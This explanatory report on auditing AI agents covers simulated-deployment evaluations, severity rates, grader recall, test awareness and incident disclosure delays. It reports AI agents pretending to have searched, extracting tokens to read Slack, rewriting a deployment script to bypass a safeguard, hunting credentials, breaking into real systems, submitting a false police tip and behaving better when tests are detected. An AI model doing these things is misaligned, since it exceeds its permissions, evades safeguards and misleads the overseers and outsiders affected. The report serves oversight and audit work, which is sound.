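5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Coding agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and networks. An untested model with access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For Codex, a second model therefore simulates the tools' responses. This second model can consult the original session, run commands in a copy of the code from that time, look up past tool responses, and read network services without changing them. The researchers checked the realism by asking a model to pick the real session out of a pair. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time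 without these aids and 49.5% with them, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell the difference.

The published forecasts cover ChatGPT conversations and predicted the direction of a change better than its size. Among kinds of forbidden content whose frequency changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests on deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7, which illustrates the danger of oversampling hard cases without reweighting them.

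The simulation's worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. If an agent's forecast were wrong by the same factor, a risk it put at 1 in 100,000 would really be about 1 in 5,000. Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model, mainly because many rates had barely changed.

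### Rates of severe actions

OpenAI has simulated its employees' Codex sessions for several models. The figures below count behaviour rated level 3 or above on its severity scale, which a reasonable user would strongly object to.

| System card | Model | Share of tasks with a severe action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.135% (73 of 54,218) |
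| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.063% (34 of 54,218) |

OpenAI reported in the GPT-5.6 card that Sol took severe actions more often than GPT-5.5, both in simulation and in real internal use. The rate in the table rose more than 13-fold, but the size of the real increase is unclear because the measurement also changed. Between the first and last of these cards, OpenAI went from tracking 6 categories of misbehaviour to tracking 11, and checking for more categories usually turns up more misbehaviour. The sampled tasks also differed, and in the GPT-5.6 card OpenAI described its severity levels as "not directly comparable" to those in earlier cards.

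The comparison between Sol and Astra is much more reliable, because both models worked on the same tasks with the same grader. The 95% intervals are about 0.11–0.17% for Sol and 0.04–0.09% for Astra, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. However, OpenAI found that one kind of misbehaviour, searching for credentials, was more common in Astra than in Sol, and PocketOS lost its database through a credential found in an unrelated file.

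These percentages can't be used directly in a risk budget, because OpenAI's scale measures conduct, not losses. In one flagged task, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, a user asked Astra to deploy an unreviewed change, and it rewrote the deployment script to get past a safeguard. Both are closer to near misses than to losses. At Astra's rate, a company that ran 10,000 similar tasks a year would have about six to investigate, although OpenAI warns that its employees' work differs from its customers'.

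### What the grader misses

All these rates depend on the share of severe actions that the grader, itself a model, recognizes. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI measured this share, called recall, on 21 real transcripts that it had labelled level 3. The grader rated each transcript ten times and gave level 3 or above in 97.6% of the ratings. On 63 borderline transcripts, it did so in 69%.

Ten ratings of one transcript, like ten runs of one attack, are not independent, so the 97.6% is based on 21 cases rather than 210. If OpenAI found the transcripts because an earlier version of the grader had flagged them, which would be the natural way to do it, the test leaves out the cases that graders tend to miss.

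OpenAI also tested whether the grader would detect a new kind of misbehaviour. It removed one category at a time from the grader's instructions, then had the grader rate examples from that category. The grader still rated about 95% of the level 3 cases at level 2 or higher, but it rated fewer than half at level 3. OpenAI's staff mainly reviewed transcripts at levels 3 and 4, so they could have missed most examples of a new problem. The company said it was developing additional checks for unusual cases at lower levels.

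Recall may also differ between models. The grader relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning tends to be shorter and reveal less than Sol's. Suppose, using invented figures, that the grader catches 90% of Sol's severe actions but only 60% of Astra's. The true counts would then be about 81 and 57, and Astra's improvement would shrink from 53% to 30%. Such a large gap in recall is less likely for the most destructive actions, which OpenAI says a monitor can usually detect without seeing the reasoning.

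### When a model recognizes a test

A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real use. Simulating deployment helps with this problem. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own sessions as tests or real use. It classified at least 98.9% of ordinary tests as tests, but only about 5% of simulated deployments, which was close to the rate for real conversations.

Codex simulations are less convincing. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. If Astra behaved perfectly whenever it noticed the test and normally otherwise, its measured rate of severe flags would be about a tenth too low. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol.

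Such corrections stop working when test awareness is common, or when a model recognizes a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research, a British organization that tests AI models for deception and sabotage, found signs of test awareness in 50.6% of Astra's samples at the highest reasoning setting. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment. An auditor should not count a good result from such a test as evidence, and should rely more on logs from real use and on containment.

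A model can also behave worse because it believes it is in a simulation. This was one possible explanation when Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises in 2026. To test it, Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still attacked, so believing it was in a simulation can't be the whole explanation.

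### A false tip that took 81 days to report

A failure rate is only as good as the company's ability to notice failures. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of action that Claude took during tests and internal work:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
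- getting around a token or fee that protected data
- using link-shortening services to avoid limits on its web tool

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had been told to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a police site about unsolved murders and filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about one of them. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police had not known about the tip until then. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

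The tip did little harm because the website treated it as spam. A company that counted only harms would have recorded nothing, but a more convincing tip could have taken up detectives' time. As with the PocketOS deletion, the severity grade should not depend on the lucky outcome.

In an 81-day delay, the office agent would take about 11,000 more actions and could repeat an unnoticed mistake in any of them. If mistakes can take 81 days to surface, an auditor should also leave out the last 81 days when counting clean trials, because mistakes from that period may not have surfaced yet.

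Searching old logs can also miss incidents if some of the logs are left out. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three break-ins to real systems. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that this review had missed a separate batch of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. It dated from January 2026, about eight months before Anthropic disclosed it. An auditor should check that a log is complete before analysing it, for example by comparing the number of sessions with billing records.

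After the October findings, Anthropic said it was changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). The second change is much easier to audit, because someone can test it by trying to connect.

### What an auditor should see

For a company that uses agents, an auditor should ask for at least the following:

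| Evidence | How to check it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The limit, with its unit and period | Recalculate last year's use of it | A limit per action with no yearly total |
| Severity definitions and past versions | Have two people grade the same incidents separately | A definition that changed just after an incident |
| Logs of all actions, including harmless and blocked ones | Compare them with the records of the bank or hosting provider | Logs that contain only incidents |
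| Approvals, with the time each one took | Plant harmless requests that look dangerous | Long commands approved within a second |
| Tests of restoring backups | Choose a backup at random and restore it | No successful test since the database last changed systems |
| Incident times: action, detection, notice to those affected, repair | Trace several incidents from the original logs | A repair time but no detection time |
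| The rule for tightening the limit | Find the last breach and see what happened | Breaches that changed nothing |

The rule for tightening the limit needs a trigger that can occur before a disaster. Suppose the office normally has four blocked payments to wrong accounts each quarter (an invented figure). It could require approval for every payment after any quarter with ten or more, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Any serious loss should trigger the same requirement immediately, since one loss is strong evidence that the office is exceeding a limit of 0.01 a year. The office should also decide in advance what would let it relax the rule again, because otherwise the people most bothered by the approvals will probably make that decision.

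A developer should also keep its old measurements when it introduces new ones. OpenAI said in the GPT-5.6 card that it couldn't fairly check its earlier ChatGPT forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. Running the old and new procedures side by side for one release would have taken more resources but shown whether the forecasts were right.

### Who could do the audit

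A company's own auditors can check everything in the table, provided they don't report to the people who run the agents. But they can't use one company's logs to measure how often rare losses occur. The developer can pool logs from many customers, but it has a commercial interest in a low figure.

Outside testers are most useful when they keep some of their cases secret. Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions to test auto mode. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Apollo then tested the classifier again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic reports that the strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions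 that the 7% doesn't apply to real use.

Testers also need enough time, and they need to see the model's reasoning. Apollo had only three days with Astra, and had high-volume access and visible reasoning for two of them. It couldn't see Sol's reasoning, so it compared Astra's awareness of being tested with GPT-5.5's. Three days may be enough to find a problem, but not to confirm that a severe action happens less than once in 100,000 tasks.

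Researchers without access to private logs can run a less accurate version of OpenAI's simulation on public conversations. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, using 100,000 conversations for each of three models. Their estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. When they predicted which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time. They say the method works for chats but caution that it would need separate testing for agents.

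A regulator or an insurer could be better placed than any of these to check rare losses if it could require developers to hand over pooled logs and incident times. It would need records of harmless actions as well as incidents. It would also need the right to contact affected outsiders directly, because they may not know to check their own records. For example, nobody had told the Philadelphia police to look for the false tip, which was in their records all summer.
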